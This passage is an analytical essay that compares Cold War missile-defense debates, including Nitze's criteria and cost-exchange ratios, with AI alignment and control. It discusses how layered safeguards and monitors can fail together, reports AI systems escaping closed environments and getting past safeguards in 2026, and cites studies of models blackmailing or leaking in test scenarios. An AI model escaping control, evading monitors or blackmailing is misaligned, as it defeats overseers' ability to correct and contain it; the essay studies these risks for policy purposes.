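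In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984), Charles Glaser argued that the superpowers could be less secure if both had nearly perfect defenses than if both were vulnerable. A rival that found a way to deliver 50 more warheads would gain almost nothing if thousands could already get through, but it would gain a decisive advantage if none could. Two well-defended superpowers would therefore watch each other's research anxiously and race to stay ahead. Glaser also thought that conventional war between them might become more likely, because leaders would no longer fear that it would end in nuclear destruction.

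### The case that uncertainty deters

According to a document held by the Nautilus Institute (2012), SDI's supporters claimed that a shield of three or four layers, each 80 percent effective, would let through 1 percent or less of the Soviet warheads. They thought this leaky shield would make a Soviet first strike significantly less likely, because the Soviets could not know which of their warheads would arrive.

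The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* also argued that cautious military planners assume the worst, so Soviet planners would overestimate the American shield and become more careful in a crisis. OTA partly agreed, reasoning that an attacker facing a middling shield would not know whether the defender meant to protect its missiles or its cities, and that this uncertainty should strengthen deterrence.

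The argument is strongest for shields that protect missile silos, because they help retaliatory forces survive and so make a first strike less useful to the enemy. Anna (1985), in *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, recommended starting with silos for this reason. But Anna also quoted Fred Hoffman, an SDI expert, who told senators that defenses don't come in neat packages labelled for military targets or for civilians. Anna presented this as an advantage, since a shield for silos would also protect some people. A Soviet planner could have seen it as a threat, because a shield the Americans described as protecting silos might also protect American cities from Soviet retaliation.

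Worst-case planning also affects both sides. A planner who is considering an attack overestimates the enemy's shield and holds back. A planner who expects to be attacked overestimates it too, concludes that retaliating with the surviving warheads would fail, and so has a reason to build more warheads or launch them early. Uncertainty about a shield may therefore discourage a planned attack but make a crisis more dangerous, because each side may then expect to be attacked.

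The optimists have a little experimental support. In the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games*, a set of exercises based on Asia, players were generally less inclined to ready or fire nuclear weapons, and more inclined to disarm, when more of them had defenses. But Heritage has long campaigned for missile defense, and players in a game don't face real warheads.

Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* that mutual vulnerability no longer suits a world with three comparable nuclear arsenals, because any two of the countries could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. This is a problem for the United States if Russia and China cooperate, but a shield would be an awkward solution. If each rival could retaliate with 1,500 warheads, a shield large enough to stop 3,000 could stop either rival's entire retaliation with half its interceptors unused.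 Each rival would have to plan for the possibility of facing the United States alone.

### Layers that fail together

The claim about three or four layers, like the Fletcher study's figure, holds only if the layers fail independently. If three layers each stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them, 0.8 percent get through, or 16 of 2,000. A 10 percent chance that one shared fault disables all three layers raises the expected number to 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 2,000, or about 214.

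Even the expected number, 214, is misleading, because the country would be hit by either 16 warheads or 2,000. Adding a fourth layer with the same fault cuts the expected number only to about 203, although it reduces leakage from 16 warheads to 3 when the fault doesn't occur. Halving the chance of the shared fault cuts the expected number to about 115. Unfortunately, a new layer is easy to show to a government or the public, while a shared fault may stay hidden until an attack.

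AI developers also use several layers of protection. They might train a system to follow instructions, use a second system to monitor it, and confine both to a closed network. If each layer catches 80 percent of dangerous actions, the developers could calculate the same leakage of 0.8 percent. But the monitor may be a version of the model it monitors, with the same blind spots, and a capable system may get around all the layers. Before accepting a figure such as 99.2 percent, a judge should ask what could make every layer fail at once.

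### A hundred systems or a hundred copies

A state that uses many AI systems may be likely to lose control of at least one, even if a laboratory has truthfully described each as 99 percent safe. If each of 100 systems has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

A developer would probably run many copies of one model, and copies share their faults. In the extreme case, there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a fatal flaw and all 100 copies escape, and a 99 percent chance that none does. The average number of escapes is one, the same as if each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, but the dangers are very different.

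| | 100 independent systems | 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one escapes | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more escape | About 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all escape | Practically zero | 1% |

Whether independent systems or copies are safer depends on how much harm one escaped system can do. If people and the other systems can contain it, independent systems are safer, because some will almost always be left to help. If a single escape would be fatal, copies are safer, because the chance of disaster is 1 percent rather than 63 percent. Shared faults can therefore make a group of AI systems safer, although they always weaken a layered shield.

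Real systems would fall in between. Copies that receive different instructions or work on different tasks may behave differently, while models from rival laboratories may share faults because their developers used similar data and methods. Saying that a state's AI is 99 percent reliable means little without saying whether the figure applies to one system, one task or everything the state plans to do.

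### One failure could be total

The comparison with missile defense starts to weaken here, because a shield can fail partially, letting some warheads through, whereas a single loss of control might be total. Kent estimated that 2,000 warheads could destroy about 80 percent of what the United States valued. If damage follows the simple exponential curve Canavan used, 200 warheads would destroy about 15 percent and 20 would destroy less than 2 percent. These figures leave out fallout, famine and the collapse of services, but they illustrate why even a leaky shield has some value to its owner, since each warhead it stops reduces the damage.

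An alignment method that is 90 percent likely to work leaves a 10 percent chance of losing everything. A careful government should treat that as worse than the certain loss of a tenth of everything, even though the expected damage is the same, because a partial loss leaves survivors who can rebuild.

A state bidding for AI dominance also has no equivalent of the strike on enemy silos. In the missile example, A's leaky shield became good enough because A's attack cut the number of warheads it faced from 2,000 to 200. Building a more powerful AI system instead makes alignment harder. Sabotaging a rival's datacenters might gain the state time, but it would not make its own system easier to control.

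Partial confidence should therefore permit a careful state to do less with AI than with missile defense. The state might reasonably use a 90 percent reliable shield to limit the damage from a war it could not avoid, but it should not rely on an equally reliable alignment method to build a superintelligence if it has any safe alternative.

The difference isn't absolute. OTA's limit of a few tens of explosions implies that a shield can also become useless after a handful of failures. And the accidents of 2026 showed that a loss of control over an AI system can be partial. For systems of that kind, a state could reasonably count failures as a defender counts warheads, and accept some of them. The argument for caution gets stronger as systems approach the point where nobody could stop one that escaped.

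An alignment method may alarm a rival even if the method's owner doesn't trust it. OTA pointed out that a cautious attacker would assume a missile shield might work, while a cautious defender would assume it might fail. A shield could therefore discourage an attacker without being good enough for its owner to give up the threat of retaliation. Similarly, a rival might have to prepare for a bid for superintelligence that the owner of the alignment method considered far too risky.

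### Why a hurried state may go ahead

A state in a hurry may not think it has a safe alternative. As in Katzke and Futerman's example, the less it fears losing control, the less likely a rival's success has to be to make it act. Partial confidence can be enough to make a government act even if it considers losing control worse than defeat. Suppose it rates the harm from losing control at 100 and the harm from defeat at 60, ignores what it would gain by winning, and assumes its rival would keep control. If its chance of losing control is 50 percent, it should wait unless it thinks defeat is at least 83 percent likely if it waits. If a new method cuts the chance of losing control to 10 percent, a 17 percent chance of defeat is enough to justify acting.

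In this example, the method has only made an already frightened government see the project as better than waiting, and it hasn't made the project safe.

Leaders might not calculate at all. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, suggested that leaders could launch a first strike out of desperation and fatalism. A desperate leader might see hope in a doubtful alignment method, as a general might in a doubtful missile defense, and might accept the 99.2 percent figure without asking about shared faults.

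Partial confidence can also lead a careful government into danger one step at a time. A government that would never accept a 50 percent chance of catastrophe might let its AI systems do a little more research each month with a little less supervision. If each step carries an independent 1 percent chance of an irreversible disaster, the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent after 69 steps, without anyone having to decide to run that risk. This gradual buildup of risk resembles the expansion from a thin shield to a thick one that McNamara feared, but it has no close parallel in a first strike, which a government has to decide on all at once.

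A government can gain a great deal from AI without trusting a superintelligence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by automating most of the engineering. A country with a large lead might then be able to afford the satellites, missiles and interceptors for a disarming first strike. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines around 100,000 interceptors in space, compared with the United States' current 44 on the ground.

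This forecast is speculative, and cheaper engineering would not by itself solve the problem of decoys. But the AI systems in it work alongside people, quickly and without tiring, and are not superintelligent. Pimpale doesn't discuss alignment, but a government would need only moderate confidence in such systems to let them design interceptors while people checked their work. Even a government that deeply feared superintelligence could use weaker AI to build an imperfect missile shield, along with the weapons that would make the shield useful in a first strike.

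## Apply the Nitze criteria

A partly effective shield can make its owner safer or help cause a war, so a government needs a way to judge one before deploying it. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control, proposed a standard for SDI in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. The defenses had to be effective, survive an attack, and cost less to expand than to overcome.

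These conditions are also good tests of an alignment method. But the cost condition assumes an opponent who can decide to give up, which doesn't describe the danger from a state's own AI system.

### The strategic concept

Nitze's speech set out a four-sentence "strategic concept", which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reprints. For the next ten years, the United States would seek radical cuts in nuclear weapons and a stable relationship between offensive and defensive ones. It was already looking forward to a transition period with far fewer nuclear weapons, in which deterrence would depend increasingly on non-nuclear defenses. That period could end with the elimination of all nuclear weapons, a goal on which the Soviet Union and every other country could agree.

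Nitze had drafted the concept in December 1984 with help from James Timbie, a State Department physicist, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Shultz presented it to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva the next month.

The concept had to reconcile Reagan's wish for a missile shield with his wish for deep cuts in missiles. A week after the speech, Shultz's deputy, Kenneth Dam, wrote in a private note that both were "articles of faith with the President", and that the officials who had to present them consistently could not confront such basic questions. The Soviets argued that the goals conflicted because an American shield would force them to add missiles. They would have much less reason to do so if the shield met Nitze's conditions.

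### The reason for each condition

Nitze required that a shield be able to survive an attack, to preserve crisis stability. The Los Angeles Times' *Standards for ‘Star Wars’ Modified* quotes his warning that defenses an enemy could easily destroy "would themselves be tempting targets for a first strike". If a shield depends on 20 satellites that the enemy can destroy in an hour, the enemy has a reason to attack them immediately in a crisis. The owner knows this, so it has a reason to act while it still has a shield.

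Nitze's condition about cost concerned arms-race stability. Extra defenses had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to build more offensive weapons to overcome them. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes him as saying that otherwise the shield could encourage more weapons and countermeasures instead of a shift from offense to defense. McNamara had made this objection to a heavy shield in 1967, and Nitze turned it into a test that a future shield might pass.

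Nitze hardly needed to explain why a defense should be effective. Time and the Los Angeles Times left that condition out and counted only two in his speech, while later writers usually count three. In Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (2010), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, counts three and quotes Nitze's promise that if technologies failed the tests, "we are not about to deploy them".

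Reagan made two of the conditions official on 30 May 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 172 (NSDD-172), *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*. He wrote that his administration would consider defenses desirable only if they were survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The survivability condition was meant to address the fear that SDI would harm crisis stability, and the cost-effectiveness condition the fear that it would set off a runaway increase in Soviet offensive weapons. Reagan called cost-effectiveness "much more than an economic argument" because its purpose was to discourage the Soviets from responding.

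NSDD-172 was mainly an instruction about public relations. Officials had described SDI inconsistently that spring. Reagan wanted them to describe it clearly and consistently, and he required them to get his national security adviser's approval for major statements about it.

### How officials loosened the conditions

By April 1985, two months after the speech and years before anyone could have built the shield, officials were saying that it had to be only "reasonably survivable", the Los Angeles Times reported. Nitze had started this himself with a sensible clarification. He said he had never required every part to survive, only that the system should have enough spare capacity to keep working if it lost one radar or satellite. Fred Iklé, the under secretary of defense for policy, went further. He said that survivability was a matter of degree, that it depended on the enemy's attack, and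 that it wasn't worth making too much of it.

Iklé also said it should not be decisive if defense cost 10 percent or even 100 percent more than offense. An unnamed State Department official argued that the United States was richer than the Soviet Union and could afford a less favorable cost ratio, though a defense that cost 100 times as much as offense would be a different matter. Nitze replied that he disagreed with this official and believed everyone else in the administration did too, but he denied that Iklé's views conflicted with his own.

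They plainly did conflict. If defense costs twice as much as offense, the Soviets can cancel two dollars of American spending with one of their own, which gives them the incentive Nitze wanted to remove. A richer country might still win, but only through the arms race the condition was supposed to prevent.

Reagan's directive restored the condition on paper, but not for long. Fred Hiatt and Rick Atkinson of the Washington Post reported, apparently in the spring of 1986, that the Pentagon had rejected Nitze's formula in the preceding months. Their article is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *Strategic Defense Initiative V (5 of 6)*. Robert Perret, who headed systems analysis at Lawrence Livermore, one of the country's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, told them he still accepted the formula, because a defender whom the enemy can wear down will lose.

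Some of SDI's supporters thought Nitze had never meant the shield to meet his criteria. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had led the lobbying group High Frontier, said that Nitze had introduced them to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had served on Nitze's delegation in earlier arms talks, answered that the criteria would kill only an early and imprudent deployment of something nobody knew would work. Nitze's memoir partly supports both men. According to Costlow, Nitze wrote that American technology could not meet the cost condition at the time, but that an unexpected breakthrough was possible and could have given the United States leverage in negotiations.

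The conditions survived mostly because Congress took them up. According to the General Accounting Office's *Strategic Defense System* (1990), the country would not deploy the system unless the president certified to Congress that it would stay effective during a war. In 1991 Congress stopped funding the space-based part, using criteria very similar to Nitze's, according to Vaughn's US Army War College paper, *The Nitze Criteria and the Bush Missile Defense Architecture* (2002). A laboratory that sets its own conditions for trusting an alignment method will face similar pressure to loosen them, as Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause suggests. Its conditions are more likely to last if someone outside the laboratory can enforce them.

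### Working out a cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio makes Nitze's cost condition precise. It is the attacker's cost of getting one more warhead through divided by the defender's cost of offsetting it. A shield meets the condition if the ratio is above one. In 1985 a Pentagon official estimated that defense might cost half as much as offense in the following decade, which would give a ratio of 2. Iklé was willing to accept a ratio of 0.5, meaning defense would cost twice as much as offense.

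Vaughn's figures allow a rough calculation for the first phase of SDI. The CIA estimated that the Soviets had as many as 1,800 intercontinental missiles and could build another for less than $100 million. A Lawrence Livermore study found that the shield could stop 15 to 20 percent of them, or about 300. The Soviets could have replaced 300 missiles for $30 billion, while the Reagan and Bush administrations estimated that the first phase would cost about $50 billion. The ratio of replacement cost to shield cost is 0.6, so the shield fails Nitze's cost criterion. With the GAO's higher range of $69.6 billion to $87 billion, the ratio falls to between 0.34 and 0.43.

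These figures are less certain than they look. If the shield stops one missile in six, however many the Soviets launch, it will also stop one in six of the replacements. The Soviets would then need 360 new missiles, costing $36 billion, and the ratio would rise to 0.72. The $50 billion also presumably includes one-time costs, so a later addition to the shield might do better than the first phase. A strict marginal test would compare the cost of the next few interceptors with that of the next few missiles.

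But the Soviets could also have shot down the satellites, which would have been much cheaper than building more ballistic missiles. Each SDI satellite would have cost nearly $100 million to build and launch, and Vaughn reports that a missile to shoot it down might have cost only a few million. If that missile cost $5 million, the ratio would be 0.05. An attacker will choose the cheapest way to defeat a shield, so a shield that can't survive attack will usually fail the cost test too.

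Costlow, who used to work on missile defense policy at the Pentagon, thinks the cost condition has far too much influence. He points out that the newest American aircraft carrier cost about $13 billion and that a weapon able to sink it would cost far less, yet nobody rejects carriers for that reason alone. But Nitze's condition was more about how the other side would respond to a shield than about value for money. A carrier doesn't threaten Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it gives Russia much less reason to build more of those weapons.

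Costlow argues more convincingly that the condition assumes an adversary that knows the cost ratio, is willing and able to spend the money, and does not already believe it can defeat the shield. North Korea, for example, may be unable to afford a response that would be easy for Russia. The condition is useful only against an opponent that makes this sort of calculation, which matters when the opponent is an AI system.

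### Does the alignment method survive?

An alignment method could work well in a laboratory but fail when somebody changes, steals or attacks the system. Anyone who claims a breakthrough should specify which of these events the method can withstand.

Developers usually keep training a model after first aligning it, and every round changes it. Reinforcement learning may teach a model that breaking a rule gets results. OTA had a similar worry about changes to SDI's software. A laboratory that claims a breakthrough should be able to say how much further training its method tolerates, and should repeat its tests after each round.

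Theft of the model is harder for a safety method to survive. A thief who copies a model gets whatever good behavior its training has produced, but not the monitors and closed networks that surround it, and can then train the good behavior away. So a method might work perfectly for the model's owner and still do nothing about the stolen copy. Missile defense has no close equivalent, because a spy who steals the plans for a shield may learn how to get past it but does not come away with something that newly endangers him and everyone else.

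The method also has to carry over when AI systems design their successors, because an intelligence recursion might leave people no time to reapply it to each generation. The employees who told Axios in November that unreleased models had become harder to control were describing models built by people. The method would probably face a harder test when one AI system builds the next.

An attack on the project could leave the AI system running after its safeguards have stopped. A power failure might shut down the monitors first, or the staff might move the system to a backup site without monitors. A government at war might turn off the monitors to free their computing power for other uses. Nitze's clarification about spare radars and satellites suggests switching off each safeguard in turn to test whether the others still keep the system under control.

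AI safeguards also have to withstand the system they guard. A missile shield's attackers are all outside it, but in OpenAI's escapes of July and September 2026, the company's own AI systems got past its safeguards without any rival government having to act.

### Tampering with the safeguards

A rival that tries to mislead an AI could unintentionally help release it from human control. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman considers what might happen if nuclear powers used superintelligent AI in their nuclear command systems. Each side would have reasons to deceive the other's AI, for instance by poisoning its data or faking what its sensors detect. If the features that keep the AI aligned are part of how it perceives the world, constant false information could weaken or disable them. Rehman fears a feedback loop in which the AI responds to the stress by becoming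 more autonomous and more defensive.

Rehman offers this as a possibility and cites no experiment demonstrating it. It also depends on how the safeguards work. False sensor readings might corrupt an AI's judgment about when to obey, but a physical switch that cuts its power would still be effective if people knew when to use it.

If he is right, safeguards differ from the defenses Nitze worried about, which were tempting to attack because destroying a shield's satellites lets the enemy's missiles through. Attacking a superintelligence's safeguards is dangerous, because the attacker may become one of its victims. Rehman thinks nuclear powers who understood this might decide, openly or tacitly, not to interfere with such systems in certain ways.

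Fragile safeguards could therefore discourage an attack, unlike a fragile missile shield, which invites one. A government might even be tempted to leave its safeguards fragile to deter rivals from interfering. This would be reckless, since an accident or an attacker unaware of the safeguards could break them just as easily.

Fragile safeguards are also a problem for MAIM, because hackers who try to degrade a rival's training run might damage its safeguards without stopping the run. Suppose a rival's project has a 5 percent chance of ending in loss of control. Sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, a 20 percent chance of having no effect, and a 20 percent chance of leaving the AI just as capable but damaging its safeguards, which raises the chance of losing control to 50 percent. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 5 percent plus 0.2 × 50 percent, or 11 percent, so sabotage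 more than doubles the risk even though it usually stops the project. Cutting off a datacenter's power would be safer in this respect than corrupting its data, but more openly hostile.

### What does more assurance cost?

Nitze's opponent was a state that could choose whether to add warheads. An alignment method has to counter two threats. The first is the danger from the owner's own AI system, which grows as the owner makes the system more capable, and the second is the rival state. A method may pass the cost-effectiveness test against one and fail it against the other, so anyone who says that a method passes has to specify which threat they mean.

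When the danger comes from the system itself, the question is whether assurance (the testing, monitoring and containment that give developers grounds for confidence) costs less than the capability it has to cover. The nearest equivalent of the cost-exchange ratio is the cost of building a more capable system divided by the cost of assuring it.

In the table below, a laboratory's first system costs $10 billion to build, and each new one costs twice as much as the last. Assurance for the first system costs $2 billion. That 20 percent share comes from OpenAI's figure for the computing power used in monitoring, which is only part of what assurance would involve. The other figures are invented.

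| System | Cost of building it | Assurance, if its cost doubles each time | Ratio | Assurance, if its cost quadruples each time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 billion | $2 billion | 5 | $2 billion | 5 |
| Second | $20 billion | $4 billion | 5 | $8 billion | 2.5 |
| Third | $40 billion | $8 billion | 5 | $32 billion | 1.25 |
| Fourth | $80 billion | $16 billion | 5 | $128 billion | 0.63 |

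If the cost of assurance doubles with each new system, the method always passes. If it quadruples, the method passes for three systems and fails on the fourth. A laboratory that had budgeted one-fifth of the building cost for assurance would then have $16 billion for work that costs $128 billion. The two cases are identical for the first system, so a single figure such as OpenAI's 20 percent can't show which case applies.

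Passing or failing also has different consequences for AI. A Soviet planner who saw that each new missile cost more than the interceptors to stop it had a reason to build fewer missiles. The danger from an AI system won't shrink just because assurance is cheap. Only the owner responds to the price, and the owner pays for both the capability and the assurance. If assurance is cheap, the owner will probably build more capable systems sooner. If it is expensive, the owner may build less, or build just as much and skip some of the assurance.

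Iklé's view that an unfavorable price need not be decisive is therefore more reasonable for AI than for SDI. If $128 billion would keep the fourth system under control and the owner could afford it, a ratio of 0.63 would be no reason to refuse. The more important questions are whether the owner will pay and whether money is enough. If researchers need two years to understand a system and its successor arrives in six months, a larger budget may not help much.

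Against a rival state, Nitze's test works more as he intended, because a rival can compare prices. Suppose the rival builds equally capable systems at the same cost but skips assurance. It pays $80 billion for the fourth system, while the careful owner pays $96 billion if the cost of assurance has doubled with each system and $208 billion if it has quadrupled. The ratio of the rival's cost to the owner's is 0.83 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. The owner fails the test in both cases because it pays for assurance on top of the same capability. A method can therefore pass the test easily against the danger from the system and still leave its owner at a disadvantage in a race.

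But the rival's $80 billion leaves out the risk of skipping assurance. If skipping it creates a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the rival $500 billion, the rival's expected cost rises by $100 billion, to $180 billion. The ratios become 1.9 and 0.87, so the owner now passes if its assurance is cheap. The rival will count the extra $100 billion only if it fears losing control of its own system, so whether the method passes against a rival depends partly on how much the rival fears that.

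Tampering needs a separate calculation. If a rival can corrupt a system's data for $50 million and the owner must spend $500 million to prevent it, the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 0.1, about as bad for the defender as that of an SDI satellite facing a cheap missile. The rival may still hold back if it believes Rehman's warning about what tampering might release.

### The evidence at the end of 2026

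| Condition | Evidence that a claim would need | What is known at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The method is effective. | Developers correctly predict how more capable models will behave, and outsiders design the hardest tests. | OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had become harder to control. |
| It survives change and attack. | The method still works after further training, after a handover to a successor, under deliberate tampering and with any one safeguard switched off. The developers can also say what a thief could do with a stolen copy. | OpenAI's systems got out of closed environments in July and September. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but outside evaluators had not verified this when it resumed training. Rehman's argument about tampering is theoretical.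 |
| More assurance costs less than the capability it covers. | Developers publish the cost of building and of assuring several successive systems, judged by the same standard of safety. A claim about a rival also needs an estimate of what the rival would pay to compete or interfere. | OpenAI's 20 percent is one company's figure for one part of assurance, and it shows no trend. |

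## Check whether the protective techniques also add power

A missile shield could pass all of Nitze's tests and still alarm a rival if its parts were also useful for attack. Soviet officials made this complaint about SDI. They called its components "space strike weapons", a term that covered orbiting devices that could hit targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight.

Alignment techniques raise a similar problem. A technique that helps developers control an AI system may also make it more capable, or more useful to a government that wants to coerce others. Such uses were mostly a side effect of SDI's technology, but they are much closer to the purpose of alignment.

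### What Soviet officials feared

SDI planned to use lasers and particle beams to destroy missiles from a distance with concentrated energy. It also planned interceptors and a battle-management system that combined sensors with the software Parnas distrusted.

The beams caused particular concern. In June 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon. He argued that a disarming first strike with lasers would be no different from one with missiles, except that it could be almost instant. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which gives the other side a little time to decide what to do. A Soviet study group led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev and the defense analyst Andrei Kokoshin had warned in 1984 that beam weapons would be especially effective in a first strike, for blinding command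 centers and disrupting communications.

Gorbachev also told Reagan that each side had to judge a weapon by its capabilities and could not rely on assurances of good intentions. McNamara had reasoned the same way in 1967. But Soviet officials wanted more trust for their own lasers. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), reporters asked General Nikolai Chervov about American charges that the Soviet Union had huge laser test facilities in Central Asia, and he answered that Soviet lasers were for experiments and for locating satellites. He wanted to ban only lasers intended as space strike weapons.

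### Attacks on satellites

The fear about satellites was well founded. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) concluded that even a poor missile defense would probably be excellent at destroying satellites.

A satellite is a much easier target than a warhead. It follows a known path, as PLRC, a group critical of missile defense, pointed out, so an attacker can predict where it will be. The attacker can also choose when to shoot, and there are far fewer satellites than warheads. A shield that could stop only 3,000 of 30,000 warheads would be nearly worthless for protecting cities, but a tenth of its interceptors would be enough to fire three at each of 100 important satellites.

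This answers a complaint from SDI's supporters. In *A Shield, Not a Sword* (1988), written for the Heritage Foundation, the defense consultant Samuel Cohen accused opponents of claiming both that SDI would not work and that it was dangerously powerful. Both claims can be true if a system fails against missiles but works against satellites.

According to OTA, the US Army tested a type of interceptor in 1984 that would have some ability to attack satellites. A laser on the ground would get few chances at any one satellite but could shoot cheaply and repeatedly, while a laser in orbit might destroy several satellites in quick succession. A battle-management system can't destroy anything by itself, but its sensors could track satellites and provide targeting data to weapons.

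Destroying satellites could also help prepare for a nuclear attack, because the superpowers used them to detect missile launches. OTA thought the United States depended on satellites more than the Soviet Union did, since American forces were spread around the world and the Soviets could use landlines for much of their communication. The Soviet missile defense around Moscow already had nuclear-armed interceptors that could reach low satellites. Both sides therefore had reason to fear an attack on their satellites.

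The ABM Treaty banned space-based missile defenses. These defenses could also have attacked each other, which would have created the temptation to strike first that Nitze warned about. OTA listed several ways to protect satellites, including decoys, spares and hardening, but doubted that they would always save large satellites from the most advanced weapons.

Some of SDI's supporters accepted that missile defenses would inevitably be able to attack satellites. They therefore argued against banning anti-satellite weapons, since a ban would also have blocked missile defenses.

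### Attacks on aircraft and targets on the ground

The fears about targets on the ground were weaker, although some American scientists took them seriously. In 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, of the think tank R&D Associates, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could burn down a city in minutes. They warned in their seven-page paper that almost every statement needed further study.

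A general would prefer nuclear weapons to lasers. A 25-megawatt laser would have to fire continuously for roughly five years or more to deliver the energy of a one-megaton explosion. It could do damage with far less energy by starting fires that spread, as Latter and Martinelli had in mind, but the damage would then depend on the weather and on how well the city burned.

In March 1986 the physicists Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin briefed the State Department for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. They judged lasers inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos. They thought soft targets, such as aircraft and submarines in port, were more plausible. The most potent offensive use, they thought, might be to blind people over large areas. They considered such weapons technically feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones.

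Cohen made many of the same points for SDI's supporters, adding that clouds would weaken a laser beam. Robert English, a critic of SDI, had argued that an attacker could wait for a clear day. Cohen replied that a weapon that needs good weather adds little to an arsenal of missiles that can be launched in any weather. English was right that the attacker chooses when to strike, but even on a clear day, a laser that can't destroy silos would leave most of the enemy's land-based missiles ready to retaliate.

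Cohen thought interceptors would be even less useful against targets on the ground. They would lose speed and accuracy in the atmosphere, and covering thousands of Soviet targets would take far more than the one to two thousand satellites a missile defense might need. They would also need different sensors, because a rocket in flight is easy to damage, while a target on the ground can be hidden or hardened cheaply. A battle-management system designed to follow missiles would therefore need substantial changes to direct such an attack.

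The fear about aircraft falls somewhere in between. Cohen himself hoped SDI's technology would lead to lasers and fast projectiles for use against aircraft, battlefield missiles and command centers in a conventional war. He denied that the program would produce useful strategic weapons, but he considered these conventional offensive uses an advantage.

The official American reply was less careful. In June 1985 a State Department special report described SDI as a search for "defenses that threaten no one". It was broadly true that the defenses would not threaten silos, but they could threaten satellites. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan told Gorbachev that SDI was not meant to attack targets on the ground, and that no weapon was more reliable, more effective or faster than a ballistic missile. A laser would have been faster, but he was right that the United States already had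 better ways to destroy Soviet cities. After an earlier summit, Nitze had privately told Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced".

### Human feedback and the smaller model

Researchers have been finding similar overlaps in AI for years. In 2022 OpenAI asked people to compare answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with answers from a version of InstructGPT that had 1.3 billion. The raters preferred the smaller model's answers.

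The small model had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first model (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025, *Misalignment or misuse?*). InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions, while GPT-3 had learned to continue a piece of text, which isn't always the same as doing what the user wants.

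RLHF made the small model's existing knowledge much easier to use, though it didn't give it the larger model's knowledge. OpenAI developed the method partly as alignment research and then used it to make a commercial product, ChatGPT.

### How far safety scores follow capability

Two years later, a broader study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), examined whether models that score well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote it and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

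The researchers combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the rankings were identical, while a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to be less safe.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
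|---|---|
| Reading long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% to 78.7% |
| Resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

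About half the safety tests mostly measured capability. On those tests, a company could raise its safety score by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting this as safety progress "safetywashing". But the correlations don't show what any particular alignment technique does. Larger models score higher on tests of moral knowledge whether or not anyone has worked on their alignment. To find out whether a technique adds power, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without it.

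Newer studies point to a looser connection, especially for models that act on their own. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One test asked models to judge whether records of an AI system's actions were unsafe. Its correlation with general knowledge depended heavily on the scoring method. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.71 when the score counted both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only how often a model recognized safe ones.

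Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The sample is small, so this correlation may not hold in a larger one. In the same study, an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when the researchers looked at 18.

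Comparisons between generations also show no consistent link between capability and safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, by up to 22.8 percentage points. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety-specific training made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

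So developers can improve safety without simply building a more capable model, and some techniques for doing this add little power. But nearly all this evidence is about what models can do or tend to do. It doesn't measure how much more useful a model becomes when its owner can rely on it, which matters more for coercion.

### When AI systems do the alignment research

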